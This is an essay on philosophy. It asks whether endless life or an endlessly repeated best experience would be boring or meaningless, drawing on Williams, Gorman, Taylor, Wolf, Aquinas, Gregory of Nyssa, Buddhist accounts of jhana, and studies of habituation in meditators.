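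Gorman's *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* gives a fuller account of what this boredom detects. After seven hours of work, a dedicated mathematician has had enough, although nothing about mathematics has changed. Gorman's explanation is that taking an interest in something means using abilities such as attending, remembering and assessing, and a person can run out of ways to use them on it. The mathematician's boredom is fleeting, a kind of tunnel vision, and she will find plenty to think about in the morning. Someone who has seen a favourite film hundreds of times may be permanently and correctly bored with it, but she can still do other things. Gorman thinks Williams feared "insurmountable overall boredom", in which a person sees, correctly, that nothing could hold her interest again.

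This account also helps with a puzzle about repetition. Timothy Chappell (not the Chappell of *Value Holism*) asked whether climbing the same mountain twice counts as repetition, and whether it matters if the route and the weather are the same. For Gorman, an activity is repetitive for a particular person if it offers her only what she has already used up. This is close to Yudkowsky's learning test, but it covers anything a person could care about, not just what she could learn.

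Boredom of this kind still differs from having nothing to live for. Jeremy Wisnewski, another critic of Williams, suggested in 2005 that by "boredom" Williams just meant the absence of categorical desires. Gorman replies with the example of Eternally Sleeping Beauty, who remembers none of her earlier times awake and has never formed a categorical desire. It would be odd to call her bored. She is like an inhabitant of the replay whose memory vanishes after every run, and Williams's argument from boredom doesn't apply to either of them.

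### The argument step by step

Gorman reconstructs the argument in thirteen steps, which come to this:

1. Anyone with no categorical desires will become permanently and intolerably bored.
2. Anyone who is permanently and intolerably bored has no reason to live.
3. So anyone with no categorical desires will come to have no reason to live.
4. **Any particular categorical desire would be exhausted in a finite time.**
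5. **There are only finitely many categorical desires to pursue.**
6. So anyone who pursued them all would run out in a finite time.
7. An infinite time is longer than any finite time.
8. So an immortal who pursues categorical desires will come to have no reason to live.
9. Someone who doesn't pursue any has no reason to live in the first place.
10. Either way, an immortal ends up with no reason to live, which is undesirable.

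The argument depends mainly on steps 4 and 5. Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, reject its conclusion for several kinds of boredom and several kinds of immortality. They complain, in a passage that Gorman quotes, that Williams's defenders picture a person's projects as books in a large but finite library. Gorman thinks the comparison is apt. If the library held 10,000 projects and each lasted 50 years, a reader would finish in 500,000 years. She would never finish if one book were endless or if the library kept growing. The argument also assumes that she can't enjoy reading the same books again.

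### Interests that might last forever

Fischer argues that some pleasures are repeatable. People who have enjoyed good food, sex or beautiful music generally want to enjoy them again, and he sees no reason why this should stop. Gorman quotes a report by the philosopher Larry Temkin that Derek Parfit never tired of hearing *The Marriage of Figaro* or *Tristan and Isolde*, and that Frances Kamm never tired of visiting art museums. Such testimony covers decades at most and comes from people who could do other things in between.

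Gorman answers that boredom responds to a lack of interest, so pleasure alone can't prevent it. Bostrom makes the same distinction between Shakespeare and tea. But Fischer could reply that a person who looks forward to tomorrow's tea seems to have some reason to live until then, even if the tea will teach her nothing. Williams would probably have called her desire for tea conditional. As Mitchell-Yellin notes, though, Connie Rosati has argued that the same thing can be the object of a conditional or a categorical desire, so the label doesn't settle whether pleasure is enough.

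In 2024, thirty years after his original article, Fischer adopts Kieran Setiya's distinction between activities with and without an end point. Writing a book ends when the book is finished, and the activity can then lose its appeal. Going for a walk or listening to music has no end point, and Fischer agrees with Setiya that some activities of this kind can remain compelling indefinitely. If so, step 4 is false for them. The distinction shows that an activity need not run out by being completed, as a project does, but it doesn't show that people can't tire of it. If Fischer's argument works, it also applies to the replay, since enjoying the best experience has no end point either.

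Wisnewski attacked step 4 differently. He imagined someone who wants to be the best musician ever by mastering every instrument. Once he has mastered them all, he has nothing left to do, but a few centuries later somebody invents a new instrument and his desire returns. He could even keep inventing instruments himself. Gorman replied that the new instruments would have to be interestingly different. A guitar with twice as many strings might require new skills, but a trumpet with a slightly longer bell probably wouldn't, and probably nobody would keep caring about an endless series of slightly altered trumpets.

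Gorman nevertheless rejects step 4 and offers two desires that might never run out. One is the desire to paint one's best painting yet, which a painter can satisfy and then have again. The other is the desire to do one good deed a day, which a changing world will keep satisfying in different ways. Both examples are open to doubt. A mind of fixed size can tell only a limited number of paintings apart, so it can't keep surpassing its earlier work forever unless it forgets some of it. Good deeds require someone who needs them, and there may be few such people in a world like Bostrom's, where machines do everything useful.

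Forgetting might also let an immortal enjoy old activities again. Gorman suggests that an immortal who hadn't played the piano for a thousand years could take it up with fresh enthusiasm. But even if she had forgotten her earlier lessons, she could work out that she had probably had them at some point in an infinite past. Some people would find this thought paralysing and others wouldn't care. Gorman concludes that it depends on the person, and that nobody can find out which kind of person they are within an ordinary lifetime.

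### Interests that might keep changing

In 2009, Aaron Smuts interpreted Williams as requiring an immortal to keep exactly the categorical desires she has now. He objected that people already live with an evolving set of overlapping desires. Someone might care about football and friends at 20, friends and her children at 40, and her children and gardening at 70. She remains the same person throughout, and Smuts saw no reason this couldn't continue in an endless life.

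Williams had partly conceded the point in a later essay. He wrote that a person might be unable to care about a distant future self, but might recover an interest if he could see the series of changes "leading from here to there". This makes the second half of the dilemma much weaker. Mitchell-Yellin adds that personality changes considerably even in an ordinary life, and cites studies in which people judged whether someone was still the same person mainly by moral traits. The studies measure how people think about identity, which may differ from what identity is.

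Gorman accepts that desires can change and revises step 5 to meet Smuts's objection. There may be infinitely many projects, but each person can genuinely take up only finitely many. I am free to start learning Japanese tomorrow, but I can't make myself care about it just because I need something to do. Gorman compares this with wanting to find my seat on a plane. I want to find it only because I want to get to London, and finding it would be a strange reason for staying alive. Hobbies that an immortal looked for solely to avoid boredom would be equally empty. A real interest has to grow out of what the person already cares about.

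This is a sensible remark about hobbies, but it doesn't establish the revised step, because a person can have few options at any one time and still never run out. If each interest leads to two others before it fades, there will always be another to pursue. Gorman recognizes that Williams needs more than this, and suggests that Williams took it to be a fact about human psychology that interests eventually run out. The main support for that claim is Williams's remark about Elina that "it is enough, almost, that she has a human character at all". No human has lived even half as long as Elina, so there is little data to support this prediction. Burley (2009), in *Immortality and Meaning*, proposes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims, and suspects that the debate itself may not be coherent.

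The technology in the replay case would also be a problem for the revised step. Egan's character Peer gave himself a passion for table legs that was as real as anybody's interest, so Gorman's complaint about empty hobbies doesn't apply to him. Williams could still object that Peer's enthusiasm didn't grow out of anything he cared about before, and that a future of such enthusiasms would give the earlier Peer nothing to look forward to.

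Tanyi and Karlander (2013), in *Immortal Curiosity*, accept Williams's demand for a constant character but try to escape the dilemma by arguing that he overlooked curiosity. The idea is promising because a curious person can stay the same while the objects of her curiosity change. But she would still need a supply of things worth being curious about, and a guarantee that her curiosity would last. Elina seems to no longer want to know anything, so having more to learn would hardly help her.

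Perhaps only some people would lose their curiosity. Thompson (2018), in *‘Intimations of immortality’*, argues that both halves of Williams's dilemma leave out realistic possibilities, and treats boredom as a disposition that an immortal might not have. Williams could accept that such people exist and ask why they are never bored. They might be better than Elina at finding things to care about, or they might notice less.

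### Choosing without a guarantee

Williams wrote that eternal life would require something that made boredom "unthinkable." Fischer called this a double standard. Everyone is bored sometimes, and nobody concludes that ordinary life is not worth living, so an immortal should not have to be absorbed at every moment. Gorman's distinction provides one answer, since Williams was worried about permanent boredom with everything, and an immortal could put up with occasional boredom as easily as anyone else.

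Beglin (2017) argues in *Should I Choose to Never Die?* that a person should choose immortality only if becoming bored with everything is unthinkable for her, in the sense that murder is unthinkable for most people. Death would eventually end a mortal's boredom, but someone who had given up the ability to die would have no such escape. Beglin doubts that this boredom is inevitable, but points out that this is little comfort to someone making a permanent choice.

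Gorman is similarly cautious and argues that some people might be able to enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to believe they are one of them. The elixir is infinitely good for someone who can enjoy living forever and infinitely bad for someone who can't. Refusing it gives either person an ordinary life of finite value. Expected value can't settle whether to take it, because a chance of infinite gain and a chance of infinite loss don't add up to a definite number.

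Much of this caution is unnecessary if an immortal can choose to die. Fischer and others distinguish true immortality, in which a person can't die, from medical immortality, in which she merely doesn't age or fall ill. Suppose an interesting year is worth 1 and a bored year −1. Someone who had 5,000 interesting years, then ten bored ones, and then chose to die would have a total of 4,990, far more than 100. But she would have to recognize her situation in time. Elina says she was bored for 200 of her 342 years, which would give her a total of −58. Boredom that works like a perception could help an immortal recognize when to stop, which is another reason for a very long-lived mind to be careful about removing it.

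In *When Death Comes Too Late*, Hauskeller (2021) defends Williams with an even weaker claim. On his reading, the argument works even if boredom isn't inevitable, as long as we might run out of things to live for, in which case we would have died too late. This claim is easier to accept but proves less. People in their eighties also risk living too long, and most of them don't think this is a good reason to have died at 70. The possibility of dying too late shows that a longer life isn't automatically better, but to show that people should refuse one, we would also need some idea of how likely the bad ending is and how hard it would be to escape.

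Fischer complains in a 2024 article that Williams distorted the debate that followed him. There is some truth in this, because philosophers have spent decades asking whether endless life must become boring, when a person offered the elixir would want to know whether it probably would.

### Too many commitments

Beglin's own argument for expecting boredom starts from Williams's puzzling suggestion that awareness of other times and possibilities would make an immortal discontented. Rosati had argued that imagining other possibilities cures boredom. Beglin thinks it could cause boredom, even for an immortal who still had projects left, because every new commitment takes some significance from the old ones. For example, if a friend told me they had 600 close friends, I would be less sure that we were close.

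Beglin connects this with Samuel Scheffler's point that people value things partly because they have too little time for everything. A doctor who spends 40 years of an 80-year life fighting malaria has given half her life to it and given up other lives she might have led, so her life can be said to stand for something. In a life of a million years, the same 40 years would be 0.004% of the total, and she could still become a painter, a sailor and a judge afterwards. Beglin argues that people who gave up mortality would probably lose this kind of significance, and that those who had built their lives around it would find the loss alienating.

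He allows that immortals might develop other ways of finding meaning, though they might have to become very different creatures to do it. His argument is therefore about people who are already mortal, and we can conclude little from it about minds that have never expected to die. He may exaggerate the danger even for mortals. Parents with four children don't usually love each of them a quarter as much as they would an only child, and some commitments might likewise survive a very long life.

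If Beglin is right, the dilution gets worse as a life becomes more varied. An immortal who takes up a new vocation every century will have had ten thousand after a million years, and may wonder what any of them meant. The replaying civilization is devoted to a single thing, so Beglin's worry about having too many commitments doesn't apply to it. But he also says that a commitment gets its significance from the alternatives a person gives up. If the civilization's members can no longer imagine doing anything else, they may be absorbed in their best moment without being committed to it.

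## Sisyphus and whether loving a repetitive task gives it meaning

Sisyphus is philosophers' usual example of someone absorbed in one thing forever. In the Greek myth, the gods condemn him to push a stone up a hill in the underworld, but it always rolls back down and he has to start again. In *The Myth of Sisyphus*, the French writer Albert Camus (1942) recounts a version in which Sisyphus's crime was to get leave from the underworld to punish his wife, then stay on earth for years because he loved the sun and the sea. Camus calls him "the absurd hero" and sees his punishment as an image of human life. He argues that a life without God doesn't give people a reason for suicide. They can respond with lucidity, which means facing the futility of the task without comforting illusions. A person who does this can still live for the beauty and pleasure of the moment, and Camus concludes that "one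 must imagine Sisyphus happy".

### A drug and a temple

The American philosopher Richard Taylor asked what makes this life bleak. In *The Meaning of Life*, the last chapter of his book *Good and Evil* (1970), he changes the story one detail at a time. If the stone were a pebble that Sisyphus could carry without effort, his task would be just as meaningless. Using a different stone on each trip wouldn't give it meaning, and neither would having two people pass a precious gem back and forth forever. In all these cases, the work leads only to more work. But if the stones stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful, lasting temple, the labour would have a point, even if someone still thought it wasn't worth the effort.

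In the temple version, Sisyphus pushes stones uphill exactly as often as before, but Taylor's verdict changes. His complaint is therefore about futility, not repetition. Using a different stone each time adds a little variety but doesn't change the verdict. Anyone who cites Sisyphus as evidence that repetition is bad has to show that futility alone doesn't explain what is bad about his task.

Taylor then changes Sisyphus instead of the task. The gods take pity on him and put a substance in his veins that makes him want only to roll stones. As soon as one reaches the top, he is restless to roll another, and he feels as if he had entered heaven. Taylor calls this mercy perverse because nobody has any reason to want to roll stones, and he insists that the task is as meaningless as ever. Yet Sisyphus's life now has a meaning for him, and Taylor decides that this may be the better kind of meaning.

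Suppose Sisyphus hates rolling stones but longs to build a temple, and after ages of toil he completes it. He can now rest and admire it for eternity, which Taylor calls "infinite boredom". Achieving a purpose leaves nothing to do, so Taylor thinks the meaning has to come from the doing. He believes all living things are in this position. Glow-worms in the caves of New Zealand lie in the dark for months, catching insects, only to become winged adults that live for a day or two and lay eggs. People build houses that fall down, and their children build more. Though all this looks pointless from the outside, migrating birds would gain nothing from a comfortable cage, because it is in their nature to fly.

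Taylor's comparison is unfair to the temple builder. He gives the drugged man an endless task and a desire that never fades, while the builder gets a finished task and no new desire. A builder who wanted to start another temple would avoid the boredom and still have a finished temple. The gods could also have given him a drug that made him love looking at it. If wanting what you have is enough for meaning, then an eternity of looking would be meaningful too, and so would the replay. Taylor might refuse to go that far, since he says the doing is what counts, but then desire alone isn't enough.

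### Loving something that deserves it

Susan Wolf thinks the drugged man's life is still missing something. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, lectures that became a book in 2010, Wolf (2007) argues that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person has to love something worth loving and act on that love, such as by creating the thing or looking after it. A conscripted soldier who takes no pride in valuable work doesn't get meaning from it because the soldier doesn't love it, and someone who loves smoking pot all day, and can afford to, doesn't get meaning from that because it isn't worth loving.

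Wolf even doubts that the drug has done Sisyphus a favour. She can imagine only two ways anyone could find stone rolling fulfilling. Either the drug makes Sisyphus see something in the task that isn't there, or it has dulled his mind so that he no longer notices the futility or thinks of better things to do. The dulled Sisyphus resembles Williams's immortal who is content because he has stopped noticing. Wolf finds delusion more likely, because she thinks being fulfilled by something involves seeing it as good independently of oneself. Eating a ripe peach, for example, can be intensely pleasurable without being fulfilling.

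Wolf seems to overlook a Sisyphus who is neither deluded nor dim. He might know that the stone will roll back and that nobody benefits, remember everything else he could be doing, and still love rolling it, as people love a tune without thinking it matters. Wolf could reply that he feels pleasure but not fulfilment. But she would then be giving up her claim that the drug has damaged his mind, and we would still have to ask whether a life of that pleasure is good enough.

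Wolf accepts that people may disagree about whether the drug leaves Sisyphus better off overall. She says that even those who prefer him happy may agree that it would be better not to be Sisyphus at all.

Joel Feinberg's view falls between Taylor's and Wolf's. According to Michael Smith (2006), in *Is that all there is?*, Feinberg held that fulfillment can keep an absurd life from being tragic. Smith disputes this, and also thinks that human life as such may well be absurd, an idea Feinberg considered incoherent. If Feinberg is right about particular lives, critics of the replay need to show more than that it is absurd. Yudkowsky claims that almost all the value of the future would be lost, but an absurd future full of fulfilled people might lose far less.

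### Who decides what is worthy

Wolf has to explain why rolling stones doesn't qualify. She compares it with other doubtful ways to spend a life, such as copying out *War and Peace* by hand or living for a pet goldfish. Most of them are useless, and many would bore a person of ordinary intelligence. She therefore suggests that an activity is a better source of meaning if it is useful or challenging enough to develop people's abilities. Many activities meet at least one of these conditions, including friendship, politics, science, running, playing the cello and making pastry.

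These examples fit the account only loosely, though. Sudoku is challenging, at least for a while, but Wolf doesn't think a life of sudoku is meaningful. The goldfish benefits from its owner's devotion, and the copyist does produce another copy of a great novel. Wolf answers that an activity's value should be in some proportion to the time and energy a person gives it. She also wonders whether it would help if somebody enjoyed watching Sisyphus. If it would, it is puzzling that a spectator's enjoyment counts when Sisyphus's own doesn't. If it wouldn't, she needs to say more about what "independent value" means.

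Useful results don't add meaning to a person's life if the person doesn't care about them. Suppose the rolling stones happen to scare away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community. If Sisyphus is indifferent to this, Wolf thinks it makes his life no more meaningful.

When people ask who is to say what is worthwhile, Wolf answers "No one in particular". She doesn't trust philosophers or any other group to settle it, and thinks people can only pool their experience and keep revising their judgments. People can overvalue or undervalue an activity. Someone on drugs may be fascinated by counting bathroom tiles, while Tolstoy went through a period when he saw no value in his own books. Agreement within a community doesn't settle the question either, because whole societies can be mistaken. Another approach appeals to what an ideally informed and sensitive judge would value, but it's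 unclear why an imaginary person's approval should make something valuable. If the judge merely detects value, we still don't know what value is. Wolf calls this an unsolved problem in philosophy.

We don't need a theory of value to think that rolling a stone up a hill forever is a waste of time. Endlessly replaying an experience is harder to judge when that experience is, by definition, the best possible one. Wolf expects that almost anything many people have valued for a long time is valuable, but no community has had to judge the billionth repetition of anything.

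Her account also gives no reason to condemn repetition itself. Caring for a frail parent means doing much the same things every day, and she counts such devotion as a source of meaning. She even accepts that two people who benefit each other may add meaning to each other's lives in a way that two people who look after only themselves do not. A replayed moment in which two friends delight each other could therefore be meaningful on her account every time, provided each really acts for the other and doesn't just experience doing so.

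### Taylor's change of mind

Taylor later abandoned his view. *Do desejo à criatividade* (Moncavo, 2020) traces the change to a 1981 essay. In 1999, Taylor wrote in *The Meaning of Life (III)* that if a drug made Sisyphus enjoy his task, this would "add no meaning to his living" and would show only that he, like most people, was content with a meaningless existence.

This time Taylor improves the task in stages. If the stones stay at the top and form a growing pile, Sisyphus's life is still meaningless. If other people build a temple from them without his knowledge, Taylor compares him to an ox. If he can see the temple rising and understands his part in it, he is better off but still a slave. Taylor calls his life meaningful only when Sisyphus has designed the temple and places the stones himself, and the result is truly beautiful. Sisyphus's satisfaction doesn't make the difference. Taylor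 mentions a man who spent his life making a huge ball of string, which no doubt took energy and dedication but had no real worth.

Taylor now believes that a meaningful life has to be creative, which makes novelty much more important than it was in his 1970 account. He says a robin does exactly what its ancestors did, whereas a great poem or sonata is unlike anything that came before it. The replaying civilization would fail this test from the second run onwards, and so would nearly everybody else, since Taylor accepts that few people are capable of such creativity. His examples are painters, composers, poets, writers and philosophers like himself. A devoted nurse would presumably fall short. The article does not return to his earlier worry about what Sisyphus will do once the temple is finished.

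Taylor considered the drugged Sisyphus twice and reached opposite conclusions. He may have had good reasons for changing his mind, but the reversal suggests that a reader's first reaction to Sisyphus is fairly weak evidence about what makes a life meaningful.

### Peer's table legs

Peer, who carves table legs in Greg Egan's novel, is like a Sisyphus who chose to make himself love his task. In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Calum Chace reports that Bostrom uses Peer to distinguish boredom from boringness. People in a solved world could abolish boredom by altering their minds, but not boringness. Peer isn't bored, yet his life is profoundly boring and lacks meaning.

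The example illustrates the distinction but doesn't show that boringness is bad for Peer. To show that, Bostrom needs a theory of meaning that doesn't depend on how people feel, and he borrows one from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. As Chace describes it, a meaningful life improves overall, includes some originality and helps other people. The person also devotes much of their time and energy to a purpose beyond their everyday existence. Peer's carving absorbs him, but it does poorly on the other criteria.

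Chace explains that machines in a solved world might be better than people even at bringing up children, so many of Peer's neighbours might do little better than he does. If an activity has to be useful to give life meaning, Peer could switch from making table legs to practising medicine and his life would gain no meaning. He would have to look for something challenging instead.

Carving is not obviously the wrong choice. Wolf includes cabinetmakers among the people whose pursuit of excellence can make their lives meaningful, and Peer wants his table legs to be perfect. If each leg were finer than any he had made before, Wolf would have some reason to count his work as meaningful. But Yudkowsky's complaint was that the last leg taught Peer nothing, and a cabinetmaker who had stopped improving and whose furniture nobody used would be in much the same position.

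### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose Sisyphus forgot each climb on his way back down. If he hated the work, this would be a relief, since he would never know that he had failed before. But the stone would still roll back, and neither Taylor nor Wolf gives any reason to think forgetting adds meaning. Camus's Sisyphus would lose the most, because he can't face his fate lucidly if he doesn't remember it.

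Choosing the desire makes less difference than one might expect. Peer asked to be changed and Sisyphus didn't, so only Sisyphus can complain about what somebody did to him. But Moncavo points out that nobody chose the desire to live, or reasoned their way to it, and people don't generally consider themselves its victims. She acknowledges that this doesn't answer Wolf, who wouldn't accept that our lives are like Sisyphus's. Still, it makes it hard to dismiss Sisyphus's love of stones just because he never chose it. It is also somewhat unclear who does the choosing when the change is drastic. Farnell's *Attempting Immortality* (2000) quotes a passage from *Permutation City* in which a woman wonders whether a man who had rebuilt himself had become resilient or "died in silence".

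Changing what Sisyphus's labour produces has the largest effect on whether it is meaningful. Wolf and the later Taylor both hold that building a temple can make the task meaningful, though Wolf thinks Sisyphus must also care about the temple, and Taylor thinks he must design it. Even in 1970, Taylor agreed that a lasting temple would give the labour a point.

Making the task more challenging has a smaller effect. Suppose the hill changed shape every time, so that getting the stone to the top became as difficult and varied as rock climbing. Wolf would have more reason to think that Sisyphus was developing his abilities, although her doubts about sudoku suggest that this might not be enough. Taylor probably wouldn't think the challenge added meaning, because the work would still produce nothing. This is the only one of the four changes that adds real variety to the task, and it brings Sisyphus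 only part of the way to a meaningful life.

### Living the same life again

In *The Gay Science* (1882), Friedrich Nietzsche imagines a demon who tells you that you must live your life again countless times, with every pain and every joy in the same order. He asks whether you would curse the demon or think you had never heard anything more divine. Nietzsche intends this idea, known as eternal recurrence, as a test of how fully you can affirm your life.

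Eternal recurrence differs from the punishment of Sisyphus in two ways. It repeats a whole life, with all its variety, whereas Sisyphus repeats one act. Sisyphus also knows that he has done it before, whereas nobody in an exact recurrence could remember an earlier run, so the thousandth life would feel as fresh as the first. Someone could therefore consistently dread the stone and welcome the demon's news that their life will recur. The fear of tedium counts against an endless task but not against a life that repeats unnoticed. That still leaves Kent's question about copies, which is whether the later runs add any value.

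The replay case repeats a single experience, like the punishment of Sisyphus, but if the civilization erased its memories after each run, nobody would notice the repetition, as in Nietzsche's story. Its members could also replay their best whole life instead of their best hour. Anyone who would accept the repeated life but reject the repeated hour must be objecting to how little the hour contains, since both repeat forever.

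## Changeless heavens and contemplative stillness

Some religious traditions describe the best possible state as one that never changes, and believers who hope for it don't think it contains too little. These traditions seem to be the strongest counterexamples to the view that a future without novelty would be worth almost nothing.

Many Christians believe that people in heaven will see God directly, which theologians call the beatific vision. Thomas Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, held that this vision satisfies every human desire. He argued that people who see an effect naturally want to know its cause, so they can't be perfectly happy until they know not only that the first cause exists but what it is. He thought the closest thing to this happiness on earth is a life spent contemplating truth.

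Aquinas gave two reasons why nobody in heaven could tire of seeing God. First, nothing becomes tedious while people still look at it with wonder, and the blessed will always wonder at God because no created mind can fully comprehend him. Second, people give up a good thing only if they find something bad in it or think it keeps them from something better. The blessed will find nothing bad in seeing God and will know that nothing is better.

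The replaying civilization could use the second argument, since nothing is better than the experience it repeats, but it can't easily use the first, which requires an object too great for any mind to exhaust. Aquinas also believed that the vision includes an abundance of every good thing, so he would deny that it contains as little as a repeated hour.

His account contains some tension, because he traces wonder to the desire to know causes, which the vision is supposed to satisfy. Perhaps the wonder that remains is closer to admiration than to curiosity.

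The vision isn't exactly repetitive either, since Aquinas held that it shares in God's eternity and so has no earlier or later instances. The philosopher Jonathan Hill notes in *In Defence of Inactivity* (2018) that Aquinas thought people with more love for God would see him more fully. Aquinas's heaven would therefore contain some variety between people, although none of them would ever encounter anything new.

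### Endless progress and satiety

Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, thought that people reach perfection by growing in goodness without end. In his *Life of Moses*, he argues that nothing can limit a good thing except its opposite, as death limits life. He holds that God is goodness without limit, so anyone who shares in it can always share in more. He adds that a person who stops in the race of virtue has already begun the race of evil.

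Gregory's main example comes from the Book of Exodus, where Moses asks God to show himself. In *Moses and the Vision of God*, a translated commentary on the scene, Gregory wonders why Moses would ask this after speaking with God as a man speaks to his friend. God partly grants the request but tells Moses that what he longs for is beyond human capacity. Gregory concludes that seeing God means never having enough of seeing him. Theologians call this doctrine *epektasis*, from a Greek word for stretching forward.

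Origen, a third-century theologian, worried that spirits might have their fill of blessedness. He believed that God created rational spirits before the material world and that most of them fell away. *The Doctrine of the Fall and Its Consequences*, a chapter by the historian Adolf von Harnack, lists laxity and laziness among the causes of this fall. In *De Principiis*, Origen considers what would happen if a spirit at the height of blessedness became sated, and expects it to decline gradually. He also associates evil with coldness, and suggests that souls are spirits whose love has cooled.

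Origen thought a free creature could grow careless about a good it had always had, though he didn't think God was boring. If spirits fell from happiness once, they could presumably fall again, but it is uncertain whether Origen accepted this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the idea of a "chronic falling away from bliss" to some of his critics.

Christian thinkers disagree about whether the best existence changes. Aquinas thought that seeing God would make a mind almost unchangeable, while Gregory thought the mind's desire would keep growing. Both relied on God being infinite, and neither gave a reason to think that a finite experience could satisfy anyone forever. Origen wasn't sure that even God would satisfy a mind forever.

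### Would the blessed be bored?

Several recent philosophers of religion, including Eric Silverman, defend a "dynamic" heaven like Gregory's. It appeals partly because it seems to answer Williams's worry about tedium, since there would always be more of God to know. Hill thinks this explains very little, because painting a wall doesn't become more worthwhile if the wall is infinitely long, and listing the endless things God could do might be as dull as listing numbers.

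Hill is no more impressed by the idea that the blessed keep getting closer to union with God. If a soul covered half the remaining distance in every age, less than a millionth of the original distance would be left after twenty ages, and each later step would be smaller than the last. Gregory could reply that progress towards an infinite good never covers any fraction of the distance, so the steps needn't shrink. Hill could still ask what the blessed would learn at each step, and he knows of nobody who has answered that in detail.

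Hill defends a changeless heaven. He argues that Williams and most of his critics treat boredom as the natural human state, which people sink into unless something keeps them interested. In Hill's view, boredom arises when a person's deeper desires don't match her situation and she can see no way to change it. A political protester's desires don't match the world either, but she isn't bored, because she can act on them. People with nothing to do usually get bored because they want something to do, but a person could lack that desire.

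Some desires end once a person satisfies them, such as the desire to win the lottery. Others, such as the desire to remain a millionaire, last for as long as the person keeps what she wants. Hill calls these "stability desires" and calls a person "serene" if she has no other kind. A serene person can't become bored while her situation stays the same. If the blessed wanted only to remain in God's presence, they could spend eternity doing nothing without getting bored.

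Hill finds a similar ideal in hesychasm, an Orthodox tradition in which monks use breathing techniques and a short repeated prayer to reach inner stillness. They work hard at this repetition, but only as a means to stillness, and they expect the work to end once they reach it.

His argument shows that inactivity need not be boring, but not that it is good, as Hill recognizes when he discusses a man whose only desire is to stare at a wall. With a wall to stare at, this man will never be bored, but few people would envy him. He is as serene as the blessed in heaven, so God must be what makes heaven better than the wall. The members of the replaying civilization could be serene too, and we would still have to decide whether they were more like the blessed or more like him.

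Hill considers virtue the most serious difficulty for his view. A virtuous person is disposed to act well, but the blessed in his heaven never act. He answers that they would act well if they had to, and that we can likewise distinguish a kind person from a cruel one even if both are in irreversible comas. This may show that the blessed can be virtuous, but a kind person in a coma has still lost the chance to help anyone.

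Hill also suspects that the fear of inactivity has more to do with the restless personalities of academics than with human nature. Philosophers rarely worry that endless activity would exhaust the blessed, and Hill argues that if God can cure tiredness, he can cure boredom just as easily. Hill cites prayers for rest as evidence that people want stillness. But tired people have an obvious reason to pray for rest, and their prayers may be weak evidence of what they would want after a thousand years of it.

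Another possible reply to Williams is that a tedious heaven might still be better than nonexistence. *Defending heaven's desirability* (Neptune, 2019) examines an argument that a person can't justifiably prefer nonexistence to continued suffering. Even if this is right, it makes heaven sound like something to endure.

### Boredom in the cell

Many monks who sought stillness on earth found it hard to bear. Evagrius Ponticus, who lived in the Egyptian desert in the late fourth century, described *acedia*, a listless misery that came over a monk in his cell around midday. The sun seemed to stand still. The monk kept looking out of the window, came to hate the place and his work, and thought about other places where he could serve God just as well. Evagrius blamed a demon and, according to Hill, thought the remedy was for a monk's worldly desires to die down until love of God took their place.

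These men had chosen a life of contemplation and believed in its purpose, so it would be unfair to dismiss their boredom as shallow. A defender of stillness can reply that the bored monks hadn't yet reached it. That may be true, but if boredom only shows that a monk hasn't reached stillness, no monk's experience could count against the doctrine, which makes their testimony less useful as evidence. Monks who found the cell unbearable may also have left, which would make those who stayed seem more contented than people in general would be.

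### Nirvana and jhana

Buddhists often describe their highest goal, nirvana, as a kind of ceasing. The word literally means "blowing out", as a flame goes out. In the early texts, greed, hatred and delusion go out, and with them the craving that keeps people in a cycle of suffering and rebirth. A person can reach nirvana and go on living for decades, as the Buddha did, so it doesn't replace every other experience with a single perfect one.

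It is less clear what happens when such a person dies. The Buddha refused to say whether they still exist, and compared the question to asking which way a fire went when it went out. In another early discourse, a monk asks how nirvana can be pleasant if nobody feels anything in it. Sariputta, one of the Buddha's leading disciples, answers that the absence of feeling is what makes it pleasant.

Neither idea gives much support to the replay. On the Buddhist account, people who wanted their best moment to continue forever would still be attached to it. Sariputta's nirvana doesn't contain even one repeated joy, so anyone who admires it must value something other than pleasant experience.

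The replay has more in common with jhana, a series of states that meditators reach through deep concentration. *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness* (Yang, Potash and colleagues, 2025) describes eight of them. The first two bring joy and bliss, the third contentment, and the fourth equanimity, a calm that neither clings nor resists. In the last four, awareness of the senses and of oneself fades, leaving a feeling of boundless space or emptiness.

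Buddhist teachers traditionally describe this sequence as a series of things to give up. The meditator gives up deliberate thinking in the second state, excited joy in the third and pleasure in the fourth. People who can produce bliss almost at will therefore learn to prefer calm, which complicates any argument that cites them in favour of endless bliss.

These teachers also don't regard the eighth state as the final goal. According to tradition, the Buddha learned the two highest states from two teachers before his enlightenment, and left both men because the states didn't end suffering. People who master jhana may spend their next life in a heaven where such a state lasts for aeons, but that life also ends. *The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption*, a 2019 study of brain activity in jhana meditators, reports that many of them see jhana as a way to develop equanimity before they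 work on insight.

Many Mahayana Buddhists also think it is better to work for the liberation of all beings than to seek peace only for oneself. This is a reason not to withdraw into stillness while others suffer. It doesn't apply to the replay case, where nobody needs help.

### Do meditators get used to things more slowly?

People ordinarily respond less and less to a repeated stimulus, which psychologists call habituation. If meditation could prevent this, an experience might be as vivid the thousandth time as the first.

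In *An Electroencephalographic Study on the Zen Meditation (Zazen)*, Kasamatsu and Hirai (1966) compared three Zen masters with four people who had never meditated. They played each person 20 clicks, 15 seconds apart, and recorded alpha waves, a brain rhythm common in relaxed wakefulness. A sudden sound interrupts this rhythm for a few seconds. The interruptions quickly grew shorter in the non-meditators but stayed about the same length in the masters. The groups were small, and the masters kept their eyes open while the others had theirs closed, so training wasn't the only difference between them.

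A larger experiment failed to reproduce the result. In 1981, Becker and Shapiro compared practitioners of Zen, yoga and Transcendental Meditation with two groups of non-meditators, one trying to attend to the clicks and the other trying to ignore them. All five groups responded alike. Antonova, Chadwick and Kumari (2015), who describe the experiment in *More Meditation, Less Habituation?*, point out that there were only ten Zen practitioners, with 3 to 20 years of experience, so some may not have practised enough to show an effect.

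The type of meditation could also matter. *Meditation States and Traits* (Cahn and Polich, 2006) distinguishes concentrative techniques, in which a person focuses on one thing, from mindfulness, in which the person observes whatever sensations arise without judgment. Becker and Shapiro found no difference between the traditions they tested, though one might expect concentration to shut out a click and mindfulness to keep it from becoming familiar.

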